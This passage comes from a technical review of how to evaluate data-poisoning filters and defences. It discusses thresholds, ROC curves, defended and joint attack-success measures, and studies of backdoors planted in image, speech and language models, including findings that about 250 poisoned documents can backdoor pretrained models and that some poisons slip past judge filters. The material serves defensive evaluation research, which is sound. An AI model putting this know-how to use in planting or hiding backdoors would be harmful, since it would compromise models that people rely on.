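TraceGuard selects a larger set only if its contrast stays high. It then searches for text that recurs in the suspicious examples, or checks for a sudden drop in the underlying scores, and may use either to replace the initial set with a better one.

This procedure can also remove far too much clean data. When TokenSwap poisons made up 25% of the data, TraceGuard removed half of the dataset, including every poison and a third of the clean examples.

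When TraceGuard missed the BadCLIP++ poisons at rates below 5%, it still discarded 10% of the dataset each time. Removing that much at random would have caught about a tenth of the poisons. The poison rate may not fully explain the misses. In the study's main experiment, TraceGuard caught all the BadCLIP++ poisons, even though the published rates imply that they made up only about 0.3% of the data. The later test used new samples of clean and poisoned data, so the filter may be sensitive to which examples are in the dataset.

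Evaluators can also easily give the adaptive cutoff too much credit. In the main BadCLIP++ experiment, TraceGuard and a fixed rule both removed 5% of the data, yet the attack's success rate was 3.2% after TraceGuard and 84.6% after the fixed rule. The whole difference came from which examples each method removed. To test the cutoff by itself, an evaluator should apply every rule to the same ranking.

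### Rare poisons in very large datasets

Poisons can be much rarer than in any of these tests. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to give a language model a backdoor. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) notes that modern pretraining datasets contain at least hundreds of millions of documents.

If an attacker places 250 poisoned documents among 100 million, a filter with a 1% false-positive rate will discard about a million clean ones. Even if it catches all 250 poisoned documents, only about one in 4,000 of the documents it removes will be poisoned.

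Whether this is acceptable depends on what the defender does with the flagged documents. Deleting them removes 1% of the data, which may be tolerable, since developers' ordinary quality filters often discard far more. But checking them by hand would take more than 16,000 hours at one minute per document.

For half of the removed documents to be poisons, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 400,000. Such a low rate is hard to demonstrate. If a filter makes no mistakes on 10,000 clean documents, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-positive rate is still about 0.03%, or 30,000 documents in 100 million. The evaluator would need to test about 1.2 million clean documents without a false positive to lower that limit to one in 400,000.

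Filtering in stages can reduce the number of clean documents lost. *Deep Ignorance* describes a staged filter that removes documents about dangerous biology rather than poisoned documents. A list of relevant terms lets 91.58% of pretraining documents through without further review, and a classifier examines the rest. If a classifier with a 1% false-positive rate saw only the remaining 8.42% of 100 million documents, it would discard about 84,000 clean documents instead of a million. But a poisoned document that contains none of the listed terms would never reach the classifier. Choosing terms is harder for poisons than for a known subject because a defender usually doesn't know which trigger an attacker has chosen.

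### Reporting results at many thresholds

Results at a single threshold can't show whether one filter is better than another or merely stricter. An evaluator can instead plot recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This requires no extra training if the scores are already available.

ROC curves can look too good when poisons are rare. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives an artificial example with a class ratio of 1 to 100, where the ROC curve looks excellent but precision is low. Most of the curve covers false-positive rates that no defender would accept. The area under the curve, a common one-number summary, has the same weakness. In one of Dey and Islam's experiments, the Confident Learning method had a slightly larger area than their own filter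 (0.959 against 0.951), but it scored about half as well on a precision-based summary that gives more weight to the top of the ranking (0.353 against 0.727).

A more practical plot shows the number of clean examples lost at each level of recall. Dey and Islam prefer this comparison because "recall at a fixed budget flatters whoever chose the budget". Their filter uses a public image model, trained without the labels, to compare each image with the average for each class. The other three filters look for poisons inside a model trained on the poisoned data. The table shows how many clean examples are lost in reaching at least 90% recall when the attacker wanted trucks classified as deer. Recall can be calculated from the other two columns and the total of 1,500 poisons.

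| Filter | Images removed | Clean images removed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dey and Islam's filter | 1,419 | 69 | 90.0% |
| SPECTRE | 10,000 | 8,555 | 96.3% |
| Activation clustering | 10,000 | 8,630 | 91.3% |
| Spectral signatures | 12,500 | 11,145 | 90.3% |

SPECTRE's recall was well above 90%, so it would have removed somewhat fewer clean images at exactly 90%, but the difference is still very large. The difference was smaller when the attacker wanted dogs classified as cats. In that case, Dey and Islam's filter removed 2,082 clean images at 90% recall, and SPECTRE didn't reach 90% even after deleting half of every class. But when Dey and Islam specified which class SPECTRE should search, it caught 82.8% of the poisons and removed 1,739 clean images. Each curve should therefore be labeled with the information the filter had.

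Some points on a curve may not correspond to a real threshold, because several images can have the same score. Another of Dey and Islam's scores counts how many of an image's 20 nearest neighbours have a different label, so it has only 21 possible values. In the truck experiment, 396 images shared the highest score. A defender who wanted to remove only 200 of them would have to choose arbitrarily, and the study's software breaks such ties by the images' order in the dataset.

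The curve can also show that no threshold makes a filter useful. Zhang and colleagues applied the quality classifier from the DCLM-baseline pipeline to the faulty text from Poison Fountain. It rated 42.6% of that text good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages. Filtering at that threshold would remove a larger share of the clean pages than of the poisons, which is worse than removing text at random.

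In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) plotted how many poisons a filter removed against how much training data it removed. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on data containing 100 poisons with false labels. After two passes through the data, they ranked the examples by loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the given answer. Removing the 6.3% with the highest loss removed half the poisons. After retraining, the attack succeeded 35.2% of the time, compared with 92.8% for 100 such poisons in their main experiment. Accuracy on ordinary validation data fell by 3.0%.

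The result depended heavily on when Wan and colleagues measured the loss. To catch half the poisons, they would have had to remove 22.4% of the data if they had measured it before any of this training, and 53.2% if they had measured it after six passes. The second figure is slightly worse than random removal. They explain that the poisons also have low loss once the model has trained for long enough. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that models generally learn backdoor poisons more easily than clean examples, so its method treats *low* loss as suspicious. A defender without poison labels could not have drawn Wan and colleagues' curves, so they would not have known to stop after two passes. The 6.3% figure is therefore probably optimistic for a defender facing an unknown attack.

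### Choosing the threshold before the test

Arp and colleagues recommend using separate validation data to set thresholds. An evaluator who instead trains a model at each threshold on the curve and reports the one with the lowest attack success makes the kind of mistake they list among ten common pitfalls in security research.

Choosing the threshold with the lowest measured attack success rate can make the filter look better than it is, partly because of chance. Suppose ten thresholds all give a true attack success rate of 24%, and results vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, about what Dey and Islam saw after filtering in the dog experiment. The lowest of the ten results would average about 20%, so the evaluator would report an improvement of about 4 points that doesn't exist.

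More training runs would fix that, but the threshold would still suit only one particular attack, which is the larger problem. The best threshold for an attack with 20% poison may be useless against one with 0.5%. A real defender also can't measure attack success before choosing a threshold, because that requires knowing the trigger and the attacker's target.

The same restriction applies to statistical guarantees. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) proves bounds on recall and the false-positive rate for a filter whose thresholds do not depend on the examples used to evaluate it. If the expected recall is at least *R*, the probability that recall on *n* independent poisons falls more than ε below *R* is at most

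$$e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

For the 500 poisons in the running example, the chance that recall falls short by more than 5 percentage points is at most about 8%. The same formula limits the false-positive rate much more tightly, because there are 99,500 clean photographs. For recall, however, the poisons within one attack may again be too similar to satisfy the independence assumption. The paper also notes that its theorem does not guarantee anything about attack success after training.

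An evaluator can choose the threshold using one group of attacks, then test the filter at that threshold on different attacks. To show how well the filter could do with ideal tuning, the evaluator can also report the filter's results at the best threshold for each attack, but should label them as oracle results and put them beside the results at the fixed threshold.

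## Measuring attack success after filtering

After filtering, the evaluator trains a model on the remaining data and tests it. In the running example, the filter at its original setting leaves 50 of the 500 poisons among 97,560 photographs. The test set still has 9,000 triggered photographs from outside the attacker's target class. Suppose a model trained on the unfiltered data assigns 7,650 of them to the target class, and a model trained on the filtered data assigns 2,700. The attack success rate then falls from 85% to 30%.

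An evaluator should report both rates, but many papers on defences omit attack success without the defence, according to *SoK*.

### No agreed definition

Researchers have no standard way to measure an attack's success when a defence is in place. Fendley and colleagues proposed common definitions, but these don't include a measure for filtering, and recent papers use their own.

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) requires that the malware classifier label the malicious file harmless and that a second detector, which flags unusual files for a human analyst, not flag it. *InceptionRAG* (2026) studies poisoned documents that a language model looks up while answering questions. It reports a "bypass rate", which is the share of attacks successful without a defence that still succeed with one. *ToxScreen* (2026) uses a "conditional attack-success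 rate", which is the share of negative answers among those that discuss the attacker's target. This rate does not depend on whether the attack was detected.

These measures can give very different numbers for the same attack, so a paper has to define the one it uses. Most evaluations of a filter need a measure of defended, joint or conditional success.

### Defended, joint and conditional success

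Defended attack success is the ordinary attack success rate of a model trained after filtering. If *D* is the submitted data, *F*(*D*) is what the filter keeps and *f* is the model trained on it, then

$$\text{defended success} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T}\mathbf{1}\left[f_{F(D)}(\tau(x)) = y_t\right]$$

The evaluator has to train a new model to measure attack success after filtering. Attack success is rarely proportional to the number of poisons, so multiplying the undefended success rate by the survival rate, which gives 8.5% in the running example, is usually inaccurate.

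The other two measures describe a set of runs. In each run, the attacker poisons a dataset, the defender checks it, and the evaluator trains and tests a model. Let *U* be 1 if the defence does not flag the run and 0 if it does, and let *W* be 1 if the attack works. Over *n* runs,

$$\text{joint success} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i W_i \qquad \text{conditional success} = \frac{\sum_i U_i W_i}{\sum_i U_i}$$

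Joint success is the share of all runs in which the attack both works and goes unflagged. Conditional success is the share of unflagged runs in which the attack works. The two measures can rank attacks in opposite orders, as in this invented comparison.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| Unflagged runs | 40 | 80 |
| Unflagged runs in which the attack works | 38 | 56 |
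| Conditional success | 95% | 70% |
| Joint success | 38% | 56% |

An attacker with one attempt would choose B, because it is more likely to both get through and work. Conditional success measures how likely an attack is to work once it has escaped detection.

Conditional success is a poor way to judge a defence. Suppose the defender makes the detector so strict that only two of A's runs go unflagged, and the attack works in both. Joint success falls to 2%, but conditional success rises to 100%. Joint success cannot rise if the stricter detector still flags every run that the original flagged.

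Each run of a backdoor attack produces a success rate, so the evaluator also has to decide when to count the attack as successful. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) treats a backdoor as successful if its attack success rate is above 50% and the model's clean accuracy stays close to that of a clean model. By that rule, the attack in the running example fails after filtering, although it still changes the model's answer on 2,700 photographs. Evaluators should therefore report the cutoff, and ideally the underlying rates, alongside joint and conditional success.

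### Flagged runs that still succeed

The comparison of A and B never counts a flagged run as a successful attack. That makes sense if the defender throws away every flagged dataset. When a filter removes only individual examples, the defender still trains on the rest, and the attack may succeed.

Suppose A works in 24 of its 60 flagged runs and B in 1 of its 20. Overall, A then works after filtering in 62 runs and B in 57, so A is ahead again. Defended success is therefore the natural measure for a filter that removes examples. Joint success suits defences that accept or reject a whole dataset or model better. Evaluators who use it with a removal filter have to state how many removals count as a flag, since most filters remove some examples even from clean data.

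Readers can't work out joint success from separate figures for effectiveness and detection. If an attack works in a share *w* of runs and escapes detection in a share *u*, then

$$\max(0,\ w + u - 1) \le \text{joint success} \le \min(w, u)$$

With *w* = 70% and *u* = 60%, joint success could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives 42%, but that assumes they are independent. A strong trigger may make an attack both more effective and easier to detect, which would put joint success below 42%.

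Older work often measured detection separately from attack success. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) used a "detection success rate", the share of the examples removed by a detector that are poisoned, and took a lower rate to mean a stealthier attack. This rate is the detector's precision, so it also falls when the attacker uses fewer poisons.

A table of all four outcomes avoids these problems. *SkillHarm* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, sorts every run by whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent completed the user's task, since a failed task might alert the user. In one type of attack, the attack succeeded and the agent completed the task in 30.1% of runs on average. The agent completed the task in 48.1% of the runs in which the attack succeeded. This second figure is a share of successful attacks, whereas conditional success is a share of unflagged runs,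 and a reader who has all four counts can calculate either.

### High recall with a working attack

A filter can remove nearly all the poisons and still leave enough for the attack to succeed. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification System* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) studied a system that recognises short spoken commands. In the main attack, 5,407 of the 85,511 training recordings contained a quiet clap and had the false label "left". Without a filter, the model classified 99.75% of the test recordings that contained the clap as "left".

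To find out how many poisons must survive filtering for an attack to work, Thebaud and colleagues used the true poison labels to remove all but a chosen number, then retrained the model. They report that a few dozen remaining poisons made the attack success rate rise sharply. Removing 99% of the poisons leaves 54, so a filter with 99% recall could leave enough for the attack to work. When they repeated the removal ten times, leaving 54 poisons each time, the success rate had a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points.

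They also tested real filters, including their own, which groups similar recordings and removes any whose label differs from the majority label in its group. The numbers of poisons left are calculated from the published percentages.

| Defence | Poisons removed | Poisons left | Clean recordings removed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5,407 | 0% | 99.75% |
| Random removal | 29.78% | 3,797 | 30.04% | 99.51% |
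| Spectral signatures | 70.27% | about 1,600 | 43.29% | 99.51% |
| Their filter, all classes | 99.72% | 15 | 5.50% | 0.25% |
| Their filter, one class | 99.72% | 15 | 0.26% | 5.15% |
| Perfect filter | 100% | 0 | 0% | 0.25% |

Spectral signatures removed 70% of the poisons, but the attack failed on only one more of the 408 triggered test recordings than it had without a filter. There were so many poisons that removing most of them made almost no difference. The perfect filter, which removes every poison, gives the lowest attack success rate that a filter could reasonably achieve. That rate was not zero, because the model still classified one triggered recording as "left" by mistake.

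The last version of their filter removes recordings only from the class that looks most suspicious, which keeps more clean data. It had the same recall as the all-classes version, but the attack succeeded on 21 test recordings instead of one. With so few training runs, this difference could be due to chance.

Other attacks had higher success rates at similar recall. When the trigger was a bark, the all-classes filter removed 97.56% of the poisons, and the attack still succeeded 22.06% of the time. When the trigger was music, the filter removed 98.61%, and the attack succeeded 20.83% of the time. When the clap was louder, the filter removed only 0.02% of the poisons, and the attack succeeded 99.51% of the time.

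A published recall figure may also come from a different version of the filter than the success rate listed with it. In one test with few poisons, the one-class version picked the wrong class and left every poison in the data, and the attack succeeded 97.53% of the time. The results table gives only one recall figure for both versions, so this success rate appears in the same row as a recall of 99.68%.

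The study dates from 2023, so its comparison doesn't show how current filters would perform. The sharp rise in success over a small range of poison counts also occurs outside speech. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, attack success was barely above the noise with 15 poisons, about 50% with 19 and over 90% with 23. If an attacker submitted 100 such poisons and the ones that got past the filter were typical, a filter with 85% recall would nearly stop the attack, while one with 77% recall would hardly affect it.

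### Poisons that filters rarely catch

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that filters barely detected. The poisons look like ordinary short answers to ordinary questions, but training a language model on them makes it favour a target such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. To measure success, the team asked each model 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite religion" and counted how often it named the target.

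They trained four models on data for each of four targets after each of six treatments, for a total of 96 runs. One treatment removed 10% of the examples at random as a control. Two filters looked for unusually frequent words, and one of them had a clean version of the dataset for comparison. Two more filters used a language model as a judge, one with a full description of the attack and the other without being told what to look for. In the sixth treatment, a language model paraphrased every answer, and no examples were removed.

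| Treatment | Poisons removed | Mean attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.51 |
| Random removal | 10% | 0.557 |
| Word-frequency filter | 4.1–5.1% | 0.516 |
| Word-frequency filter with clean data | 4.3–5.4% | 0.528 |
| Judge without information | 0.1–1.2% | 0.533 |
| Judge told of the attack | 1.4–5.8% | 0.477 |
| Paraphrasing | 0% | 0.359 |
| Clean training data | – | 0.0025 |

None of the treatments brought attack success close to the level for clean data. The informed judge's method caught every poison from two other published attacks, so the judge wasn't simply a bad filter.

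The informed judge looks more effective when compared with random removal than with no treatment. Its mean attack success was 8 points below random removal, and it did better in 14 of the 16 pairs of runs. It was only 3 points below no treatment, and did better in 9 of 16. Randomly removing a tenth of the poisons is unlikely to have strengthened the attack, so the gap between 0.51 with no treatment and 0.557 with random removal is probably noise. Nearly all of that gap comes from one model, OLMo-2, and there was only one run for each combination of model, target and treatment.

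Draganov and colleagues describe the undefended figure of 0.51 as the mean of 32 runs, but their detailed results average 0.44 over all 32. The mean is 0.51 only for the 16 runs that used data generated by the model Gemma-3. Those 16 are the right comparison here because the defended runs used the same data.

These datasets consisted entirely of poisons, which limits what the success rates can show about filtering. Removing examples made the datasets smaller but left them 100% poisoned, and even a filter with 50% recall would have done the same. The attack's success depends more on the share of poisons than on their number. The low recall is probably more relevant to ordinary datasets than the success rates are. The uninformed judge flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset but at most 1.2% of the poisoned ones, so a filter with those rates would slightly raise the share of poisons in a mixed dataset.

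The paper's main text describes one defended test with a lower share of poisons, using 25,000 poisons and 25,000 clean examples. The poisons were meant to create a backdoor that made models favour Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan. The team reports that the backdoor survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing. Their experiments that varied the share more widely used no defences, so it remains unclear how well these defences would work if poisons made up, say, 1% of the data.

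Another test shows that the number of poisoned examples left after filtering can be a poor predictor of attack success. The team trained a classifier on real examples of the poisons, used it as a filter, and then trained GPT-4.1 Mini on the remaining data.

| Target | Examples left | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 11,965 | 34% |
| Reagan | 7,549 | 56% |
| Stalin | 9,346 | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 4,266 | 36% |

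More than twice as many examples survived filtering in the Stalin dataset as in the United Kingdom dataset, but only the Stalin attack failed completely. The classifier was best at recognising the Stalin poisons, so it may have removed the examples that mattered most to the attack. However, each figure comes from a single run, and the four attacks were not equally strong before filtering.

### Deciding what counts as success

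Draganov and colleagues also used a broader measure that accepts related answers, which for Stalin are Lenin, Putin and Khrushchev. When they trained GPT-4.1 on the Stalin data, success by the narrow measure was 33% after random removal and 8% after paraphrasing. By the broad measure, it was 55% and 37%. Paraphrasing therefore appears to remove three-quarters of the attack's effect by the narrow measure, but only one-third by the broad measure.

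In a few runs the broad measure is lower than the narrow one. The broad measure accepts everything the narrow one does, so this couldn't happen if both used the same answers. The team presumably collected separate answers for each. In one case the narrow measure was 16 points higher, which suggests how noisy a test with 50 questions can be.

Exact text matching can miss a successful attack if the model's wording differs slightly from what the evaluator expected. *InceptionRAG* reduces this problem by adding paraphrases of the attacker's answer to the list of matches. Text matching can also count a failed attack as a success, because a model may mention the attacker's answer to reject it.

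Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, measured how much this matters. They studied false documents in a collection that a language model searches, so their defences act when the model answers a question rather than before training, but the scoring problem is the same. They scored the same saved responses first by whether the text contained the attacker's answer, and then by whether a second language model judged that the response endorsed that answer. The table gives the results for 100 questions from each of two sets, with one false document available per question.

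| Questions and defence | Contains attacker's answer | Endorses attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, no defence | 60 | 35 |
| HotpotQA, TrustRAG | 60 | 11 |
| Natural Questions, KeywordAgg | 42 | 20 |
| Natural Questions, TrustRAG | 46 | 7 |

On HotpotQA, TrustRAG appears useless by one measure and very effective by the other. On Natural Questions, the choice of measure reverses the ranking of the two defences.

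The judge was uncertain about 9 of the undefended HotpotQA answers and 10 of the TrustRAG ones. Even if all 10 uncertain TrustRAG answers endorsed the attacker and none of the 9 undefended ones did, the totals would be 21 endorsements with TrustRAG and 35 without a defense, so TrustRAG would still look better. In a check against human labels, the judge agreed on 64 of the 69 answers for which it gave a definite verdict on endorsement, but it was uncertain about another 26.

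When a judge scores the attacks, the evaluator should publish the judge's scoring rules. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) marks an attack as failed if the model refuses, offers unrelated suggestions or promises to help without giving any real content. It counts a short disclaimer followed by detailed harmful content as a success. The paper normally uses 208 test prompts but tests one rival method on a subset of 88, so a difference between that method's results and the others could come from the prompts.

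### Refusals and damaged models

If refusals count as failed attacks, a defence can score well by making the model refuse. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested seven combinations of defences for a system that answers questions about UK building rules. An attack counted as successful only if the answer gave the attacker's value, omitted the correct one and was not a refusal. Six of the seven combinations met the target for attack success. But those with a final fact-checking layer met it by refusing 69–80% of the questions under attack, and lost up to 74 percentage points of accuracy on clean data. The thesis recommends reporting the refusal rate and clean accuracy next to every attack success rate.

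A filter can damage an image classifier so badly that it no longer responds to the trigger. If the defender in the running example discarded all but 100 photographs, the model might do little better than guess among the ten classes. The attack success rate would then be about 10%, compared with 30% for the sensible filter. Clean accuracy would also be about 10%, which would reveal the damage.

Clean accuracy must be measured only on inputs without the trigger. Thebaud and colleagues calculate accuracy on a test set in which about 8% of the recordings contain the trigger, so their figure rises when the attack fails. It was 86.9% with no filter and 94.9% with the perfect filter. The triggered recordings could account for that whole difference.

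Some papers leave out inputs that the model already gets wrong. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) measures attack success only on inputs that the backdoored model classifies correctly without the trigger. This keeps ordinary mistakes out of the count, but it can make comparisons between two models unfair. If 94% of the 9,000 test photographs qualify for the unfiltered model and 90% for the filtered one, the two success rates describe different sets of photographs, 8,460 and 8,100. Using only the photographs that both models classify correctly would make the comparison fair.

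### Attacks prevented and introduced

A defence can stop an attack on some inputs and cause the attacker's answer to appear on others. An overall success rate shows only the difference between the two. In the HotpotQA test with TrustRAG, the count stayed at 60 by text matching, but the answers had changed. The attacker's answer disappeared from 20 responses and appeared in 20 others. Dahal and Xiong call the first share *P*, for prevention, and the second *J*, for introduction. The net reduction is

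$$N = P - J$$

which is 0 in this case. With five false documents per question, TrustRAG prevented 65 attacker answers and introduced only one, reducing the count from 96 to 32.

*InceptionRAG* runs the defence only on attacks that had already succeeded without it, so its bypass rate misses attacks that succeed only with the defence. In the one-document test, the attacker's answer was as common with the defence as without it. But only 40 of the original 60 successes remained, so the bypass rate would be 67%, which looks like a one-third reduction in successful attacks.

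Dahal and Xiong then read all 40 responses that had changed. They confirmed 16 of the 20 attacks that TrustRAG appeared to prevent, but only 6 of the 20 it appeared to introduce. In the other 14, the model mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting it. TrustRAG therefore did reduce successful attacks, which text matching had hidden. Another defence, a prompt telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, increased endorsements of the attacker's answer from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA.

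They also warn against judging a defence only by how much it narrows the gap between poisoned and clean conditions. Measured by text matching, TrustRAG narrowed that gap by 12 points on HotpotQA, but entirely because the attacker's answer appeared more often when there were no false documents.

An evaluator can test the filtered and unfiltered models on the same triggered inputs and count the inputs where the attack succeeds only on the unfiltered model (preventions) or only on the filtered one (introductions). Some of these changes may be due to chance, because even two models trained on identical data will disagree on some inputs. Training a second unfiltered model and comparing it with the first shows how many changes to expect from chance alone.

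### Easy and hard targets

An average can also hide large differences between targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, tested the single-target attack from *Witches' Brew* on 100 images of planes, trying to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other CIFAR-10 classes. They repeated each of the 900 attacks eight times. The mean success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked every time and 17.44% worked less than 40% of the time.

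These attacks faced no filter, but the same spread could make a filter's average result misleading. Suppose a filter stopped every attack except those that had always worked. Mean success would fall by about 20 points, to 59%, and the filter would look moderately useful. But an attacker who could choose among targets would pick an easy one and still succeed every time.

Xu and colleagues argue that evaluations should focus on the hardest targets, because the average success rate overstates the strength of an attack that works only on easy ones. This is a good way to test an attack method, but a defender has more reason to worry about the easiest targets, so the paper recommends finding and protecting them.

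Evaluators can sort targets by difficulty without running any attacks. Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean models on CIFAR-10 and recorded how often the models classified each test image correctly over 40 passes through the data. Images that the models nearly always got right were harder to attack. For some of the classes the attacker might want, the attack worked 47.28% of the time on those images, compared with 93.83% on images that the models often got wrong. An evaluator with a limited number of training runs could use these results to test a filter separately on easy and hard targets.

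The defended runs by Draganov and colleagues varied at least as much. After filtering by the informed judge, attack success averaged 0.477 but ranged from 0.12 (OLMo-2, Stalin) to 0.96 (Gemma-3, Reagan). The Gemma-3 Reagan attack had a success rate of 0.92 with no filtering, so the judge gave no measurable protection in that case.

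## Whether to count poisons or state their share of the data

Attack success, with or without a filter, depends on how much poison the attacker submits. In the running example the attacker submits 500 photographs, which is 0.5% of a dataset of 100,000. The same share would be 5 photographs in a dataset of 1,000 and 50,000 in a dataset of 10 million. One person could prepare 5 by hand, but 50,000 would probably take automation and many accounts. These two attacks can differ just as much in their effect on the model.

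### The same share at different dataset sizes

In an older experiment on CIFAR-10, Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the share of poisons at 1% while they increased the training set from 500 images to 50,000, so the number of poisons rose from 5 to 500. They tested two single-target attacks, Feature Collision and Convex Polytope, and two backdoor attacks. The table gives some of the success rates in per cent, plus or minus one standard error.

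| Poisons | Training images | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 46.3 ± 6.8 | 100 ± 7.1 | 5.9 ± 7.0 | 26.0 ± 4.4 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 62.8 ± 6.8 | 88.0 ± 4.6 | 9.8 ± 7.0 | 50.0 ± 5.0 |
| 300 | 30,000 | 71.7 ± 6.2 | 55.1 ± 7.1 | 30.0 ± 6.5 | 59.0 ± 4.9 |
| 500 | 50,000 | 78.0 ± 5.9 | 26.0 ± 6.2 | 92.0 ± 7.1 | 53.0 ± 5.0 |

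Convex Polytope was the best of the four attacks on the smallest dataset and the worst on the largest, while the clean-label backdoor's ranking moved in the opposite direction. The changes in success rate are far larger than the standard errors, which imply about 50 trials per figure for the first three attacks and 100 for the last. For success rates close to 0% or 100%, the team used the largest possible standard error, so those margins are conservative.

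The size of a dataset also affects how well the model learns its ordinary task. In the same study, a standard image model trained from scratch on 2,500 images classified about 60% of test images correctly, compared with 95% for one trained on all 50,000. Of the four attacks, only the clean-label backdoor was tested on models trained from scratch, so its poor results on small datasets may be partly due to the models' low accuracy.

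The team also ran all four attacks in one common setting, where success rates were much lower and followed no consistent trend. Convex Polytope's success rate peaked at 33% with 25 poisons and fell to 4% with 500.

The share of poisoned data doesn't determine an attack's strength, and neither does the number of poisons, since Convex Polytope did worse with 500 poisons than with 5. In another test, the dataset stayed at 2,500 images while the number of poisons rose from 25 to 250, and Feature Collision's success rate rose from 22% to 93%. Because the count and the share both rose tenfold, this test can't separate their effects.

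### A near-constant number in pretraining

Developers usually train larger language models on more text, so an attacker who needs to poison a fixed share of the data needs more poisoned documents for each new generation of models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities conducted the study.

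The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the data and ran each combination three times, training 72 models in all.

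The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, without further training. They gave the models 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the output, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50 on average, which meant that the text had noticeably degraded. This measure is an average across prompts rather than an attack success rate.

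The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model and dataset size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the dataset for the largest. Earlier work assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the data, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

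The experiment tested only three poison budgets, so it can show only roughly how "near-constant" the required number is. If the smallest model needed 110 documents and the largest 240, both attacks would still fail with 100 and succeed with 250. The training curves give finer evidence. Among models that had seen the same number of poisons, the curves were similar at every model size, and with 500 documents their ranges overlapped throughout training.

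Model size and dataset size also increased together in most of these runs. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, while extra clean text may dilute the poison, so the two effects could cancel out. The runs with half and double the usual data help separate these effects, but they cover only the two smaller models and a fourfold range of dataset sizes.

In a second set of experiments, the team resumed the training of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisons the model had been trained on. But the attack required more poisons when they were packed more densely into each batch, the group of examples used for a single update. The team suspects that a model learns the backdoor only after a certain number of updates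 on poisoned data, however many poisons each update contains.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the shorter training that follows pretraining. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed the success of a given number of poisons. For *n* training examples and *m* poisons, they fitted the formula

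$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{m}}$$

By this formula, an attacker needs only three or four more poisons to get the same success rate with 100,000 examples as with 1,000. The team cautions that other formulas could fit the results similarly well.

However, for every poison the team also added a clean example in which the model refused a harmful request. Poisons therefore always made up half of the examples with harmful requests, whatever their share of the whole dataset. The experiment shows that unrelated clean data barely weakens the attack. Ten refusals for every poison might still weaken it considerably.

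A language-switching test on GPT-3.5 Turbo did not use this matching. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisons to exceed 80% success in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, though most results for the largest size came from a single run. The learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, had a larger effect than dataset size. Dividing it by 16 raised the number of poisons needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The number of poisons needed is therefore nearly constant only for a given training method.

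It is also uncertain whether 250 documents could compromise a finished chatbot. The team did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the safety training that follows pretraining. In simulations with the language-switching backdoor, 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened it in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a larger set almost eliminated it from Pythia. The study covered only a few simple behaviours and did not put the poisons through a filter.

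### An attack that depends on the share

Draganov and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for Phantom Transfer, the attack whose poisons their filters rarely caught. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 on datasets of 5,000 or 10,000 examples that contained different percentages of pro-Catholic poisons. The attack was as effective with 2,000 poisons and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 poisons and 6,000 clean ones. The larger dataset had twice as many poisons, but both were 40% poisoned.

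This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for a constant number. Dataset size varied only twofold, compared with a hundredfold in the Llama tests. The team also used only one target and one model. With 50 test questions and a success rate of 30%, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points even if the answers are independent, so the test could miss a moderate difference.

The content of the poisons mattered as well. The attack's success rate was above 50% with 5,000 poisons that answered one kind of prompt, but below 20% with 5,000 that answered another kind. Reporting only the count and share of poisons would not have shown this difference, because both were the same in the two datasets.

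### Possible reasons for the difference

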